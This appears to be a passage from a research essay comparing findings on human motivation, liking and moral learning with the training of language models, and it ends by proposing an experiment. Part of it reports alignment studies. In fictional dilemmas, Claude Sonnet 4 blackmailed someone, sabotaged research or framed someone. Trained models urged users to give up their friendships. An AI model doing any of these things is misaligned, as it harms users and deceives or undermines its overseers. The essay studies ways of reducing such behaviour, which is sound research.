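| Drawing with no award | 90% | 82% |
| Drawing, then a surprise award | 90% | 82% |
| Drawing for a promised award | 50% | 50% |

The promised award comes out lowest, as it did with the children, although the calculation includes no feeling of being controlled and no loss of interest. The promise stops the drawing from counting as evidence of enthusiasm. The model would predict a fall below the starting point of 50 per cent only if it assumed that people who draw for awards tend to dislike drawing.

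Inoculation prompts seem to work similarly. Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers with an instruction to speak Spanish. The instruction provided an outside reason for those answers, and the model didn't develop a general habit of answering in Spanish. This makes an undermining effect plausible in models whose training text mentions the reward, but the evidence is only an analogy because an instruction isn't a reward.

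A model could also reproduce the effect without any training on rewards, by recognising the experiment. Psychology textbooks and parenting guides describe the 1973 study, so asking a chatbot how children behave after earning a certificate mostly tests what it learned from those texts. Parents and managers who write about rewards often assume that rewards work, so the answer may depend on whether the prompt reads more like a textbook or an office memo.

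Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, told five models that completing a task would earn them $1,000. The models then rated their motivation higher and chose that task over an alternative more often. Threats of punishment also made them choose it more often, but incentives didn't consistently improve their work. The ratings were somewhat informative, since repeated ratings of the same task correlated at 0.88 and the models tended to choose tasks they had rated higher. But the offer was still in the prompt when the models chose, as if children were drawing while a certificate was available, so the study didn't test the undermining effect, which appears after the reward is no longer on offer.

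Ordinary reward training should therefore not undermine a model's existing preferences the way the certificate did. If the training text itself promises a reward, the behaviour might carry over less to situations without one, but so far only a calculation and an analogy support this prediction.

### Familiar names and good company

Seeing something repeatedly makes people like it slightly more, and seeing it paired with something pleasant has a somewhat larger effect. Repetition in the training text also affects language models. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' judgements of what is popular match how often things appear in an open training corpus more closely than they match Wikipedia's measures of popularity. However, judging that something is popular is different from favouring it.

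Reward models provide some evidence of a link between frequency and approval. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They found that the models overvalued frequent tokens. This resembles the mere exposure effect, but the researchers didn't control how often each word appeared in the models' training data. People may also write often about love because they value it, so frequency and value are hard to separate in ordinary text.

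Parikh's study of 102 models shows that frequency alone can't explain which brands models prefer. When asked to name a running-shoe brand, the models typically named Nike, but when they had to recommend some brands and then pick one, they usually picked Brooks. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 categories. If repetition alone created liking, the most familiar brand should have been both the most often named and the most often picked.

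Parikh then followed three open models through their training. After pretraining, one model continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples, and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. The model had evidently learned which names appear with advice as well as which names are common, so pairing already affected its output.

Training on demonstrations mostly left the models' brand picks unchanged. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, changed them more. It added 11 to 24 percentage points to the probability of the brands that the wider group of models picked, and tended to favour brands that had been less obvious to the model before. Exposure does not easily explain this, because the preference data hardly mentioned brands. In 260,000 pairs used for one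 model, the better answer to a relevant request named the favoured brand only three times. The same model's choice of sauce also shifted, with its probability of choosing pesto rising from 5 per cent after pretraining to 67 per cent.

Parikh suspects that the models that judged the answers passed on their preferences. One of the three models had a single judge, GPT-4o, and that model's picks moved 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o now recommends. The timing is less certain for another model, whose sampled answers changed only during the reinforcement learning that followed.

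*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on pairing because the researchers controlled the text. They had a model generate 1,000 documents about an invented character who loves both owls and acacia trees, and trained other models on them along with ordinary web text. This alone didn't make the models express either preference. But when the researchers then trained the models to name the owl as their favourite animal, the models began to prefer acacias too. A more worrying experiment used Ducky, a character who explained science like a playful rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. The researchers trained models on documents about Ducky, then only on Ducky's style of explaining, and the models started urging users to let their friendships go.

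Across three characters and two models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers. It never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents, and it appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers when the later training used a similar behaviour instead, such as a preference for eagles. The links could also form chains. If one set of documents linked A with B and another linked B with C, training on A produced C in 64 to 100 per cent of answers.

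Sensory preconditioning is a similar effect in animals and people. If a light and a tone have appeared together, and the tone is later followed by a shock, the light can become frightening too. Hahm and colleagues' models may have linked the behaviours through a character rather than directly, but their experiment shows that pairings in training text can create new preferences. It doesn't show that a model comes to like something because it appeared beside something pleasant, since owls and acacias were just two things that one character loved.

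When the pairing is in a prompt, pleasantness seems to matter less than conditioning would predict. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. The prompt also included reviews of irrelevant features such as the packaging. Praise for the worse product made the models 19 points more likely to choose it, but criticism also made them 17 points more likely to choose it. Under conditioning, praise and criticism would have opposite effects. In other tasks, though, tone mattered a great deal, and reports of failure made models more cautious while reports of success made them less so.

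*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a related pattern in training, where a judge model's scores can pass a preference to another model. The animal named in the judge's wording determined the direction of the bias in its scores. The attitude expressed towards that animal affected only the size of the bias, and not in every case.

The effect of repetition within a prompt also varies between models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four models a series of simulated news feeds that repeated one statement, then collected 336,000 ratings of repeated and new statements. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements higher on truth, importance, sentiment and interest, which is consistent with mere exposure. Gemma-3-4b rated them higher only on truth. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change, while Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements slightly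 truer but lower in other respects. Results from one model would not have reliably predicted those from the other three. None of these changes would have lasted beyond the conversation.

### Does it help to explain why?

Parents can explain to a child that hitting hurts, or they can just punish her. In laboratory experiments in the 1960s, Ross Parke and others found that children played with forbidden toys less if the adult who punished them also gave a reason. Children whose parents usually explain also tend to show more concern for others, but this may partly be because calm children are easier to reason with. So there is stronger evidence that giving reasons helps children follow a rule for a while than that it creates lasting values.

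Explaining to a child why an act was wrong can work by drawing her attention to the victim, whose distress then makes her feel bad. The child also learns what was wrong with the act, so she can recognise other acts with the same fault. Model training has no counterpart to the first mechanism, but it can include the second, because a model trained on explanations learns to produce similar ones.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, training reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

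The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as the much larger sets of reasoned examples, even though Claude never faced the dilemma itself. This fits the idea that reasons help a learner apply a lesson to new situations.

The experiment doesn't compare reasons with punishment, because even the examples without reasons were demonstrations of good behaviour. The reasoned answers also differed in other ways. The researchers produced them by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to be honest and respect human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. In the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without this step the model still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. The reasons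 and the general quality of the answers probably both contributed.

In another version, the researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing before examples in which the assistant behaved well anyway, and they report that this reduced misbehaviour further. One explanation is that good behaviour is stronger evidence of good character when it goes against an instruction to be ruthless, just as drawing is weaker evidence of enthusiasm when a child has been promised a certificate for it. A simpler explanation is that the instruction makes good answers less probable, so training increases their probability more.

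Anthropic has since built its approach around reasons. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, quoted a spokesperson as saying that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". But a model that can give the reasons may not have adopted them. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles, the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

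It is also hard to guess how far a lesson will spread. A child who learns why hitting is wrong may stop teasing too, but training a model on one value may not affect others that seem related to people. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studied how training on one value affects others, using 66 values that developers want models to have. The model's internal activity while applying the values predicted these effects much better than written descriptions of the values did. A model may therefore represent two values differently even if they sound alike to a person.

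### Ten findings compared

The table applies the same questions to ten findings. The last column gives the confidence in the expectation for models, not in the human finding.

| Finding in people | Mechanism in people | Expectation for models | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning patterns without intending to | Tracking what occurs together | Holds | Pretraining depends on it | High |
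| Liking through repetition | Familiar things are easier to process | Common names come up first but needn't be favourites | Parikh; Bouleimen and colleagues | Moderate |
| Liking through pairing | Association, or a belief about the pairing | Training text can link preferences; pleasantness may matter less | Hahm and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues | Moderate |
| Expected rewards undermine interest | Inference about one's own motives, or feeling controlled | Not with unannounced rewards; perhaps with promised ones | Update rule; inoculation prompts | Moderate for unannounced rewards, low for promised ones |
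| Reasons work better than punishment alone | Concern for the victim, and a rule for new cases | Reasons improve on examples of behaviour alone | Kutasov and colleagues | Moderate |
| Rewards lose value with satiation | The reward meets a need | Doesn't hold in standard training | Reward models don't track earlier rewards | High |
| Rewarded actions fade when rewards stop | Learning from missing rewards | Doesn't hold once the weights are fixed | Update rule | High |
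| Early experience has lasting effects | Later learning builds on earlier learning | May hold for basic abilities, less likely for values | Networks trained on blurred pictures | Low |
| Automatic stereotypes | Associations from experience and culture | Holds | Bai and colleagues' word tests | High |
| Copying other people's rule-breaking | Permission, and learning that it works | Holds in some models, mainly within one conversation | Vaid's networks of agents | Moderate |

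### An experiment to separate the routes

For several of these findings, researchers can't yet tell whether the effect in models comes from how they learn or from what people have written about it. The undermining effect would be a good test case because the two explanations predict different results.

Researchers could train small models from scratch on three versions of the same text. One version would be complete. Another would leave out every description of how rewards affect interest, including textbook accounts, parenting advice and stories about painters who lost their love of painting once they were paid for it. The third would leave out the same amount of unrelated text, to test whether having less text explains the result.

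The filtering would be difficult because, as Hahm and colleagues' chains suggest, a model might reconstruct the effect from one passage saying that prizes make people feel controlled and another saying that people who feel controlled lose interest. Researchers would therefore also need a stricter filter that removed these separate links. They should delete passages rather than ask a model to rewrite them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences can pass between models through accurate paraphrases of unrelated text. When the model that wrote the paraphrases preferred dolphins, a model trained on them named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often.

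The activities should have invented names, so that no model could have learned an opinion about them from existing text. Small models can evidently still learn useful structure from text full of unfamiliar words. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), researchers replaced every content word in a collection of simple stories with a made-up word but kept the patterns of which words occur together. Models trained on the altered stories matched recordings of human brain activity about as well as models trained on the originals, with average scores of 0.115 and 0.107 respectively over three training runs each.

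After this first stage, each model would learn to choose several invented activities equally often. Reward training would then follow the design of the 1973 study. The prompt would promise an award for one activity. For a second, the award would appear in the text only after the model had chosen the activity, and for a third, the text would include no award. The actual training signal would be the same for all three, so only the text about the award would differ. The researchers would vary which activities were paired with which award conditions across models, and how often the promise appeared.

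The researchers would mainly measure how often a model chose each activity when nobody offered an award. They would also ask how much it liked each one, since in people the effect is larger on choices than on reported interest. If only these reports changed, the model might just be repeating what people say about rewards.

| Explanation | Complete text | Text without descriptions of the effect |
|---|---|---|
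| The model inherits the effect from descriptions | Promised activity chosen less than the others | No such difference |
| The model infers motives from more general patterns, or learning itself produces the effect | Promised activity chosen less than the others | The difference remains |
| Models have no undermining effect | No such difference | No such difference |

If the difference survived ordinary filtering but disappeared with the stricter filter, the model probably inferred it from general writing about motives. If it survived both filters, an explanation based on learning itself would become more plausible. Because promising an award reduces how much training changes the model, the researchers would also need a control prompt that made the activity equally likely without mentioning an award, such as a plain instruction to choose it.

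The models couldn't be too small, because those trained on 100 million words don't learn reliably from a prompt and might not understand a promise. The experiment would also need many training runs, since 48 pairs of runs in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* still left one small effect uncertain (p = 0.057). Dozens of runs on billions of tokens would be expensive for a university lab but cheap for a company that trains leading models.

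The same text could also separate the effect of exposure from that of pairing. One invented brand could appear often in neutral sentences, and another a tenth as often but always in a recommendation. If repetition creates liking, models should choose the common brand even when asked for advice, but if pairing matters more, they should choose the rare one. Repeating the test after preference training on data that mentions neither brand would show whether that training can reverse a preference whose exact origin researchers know.
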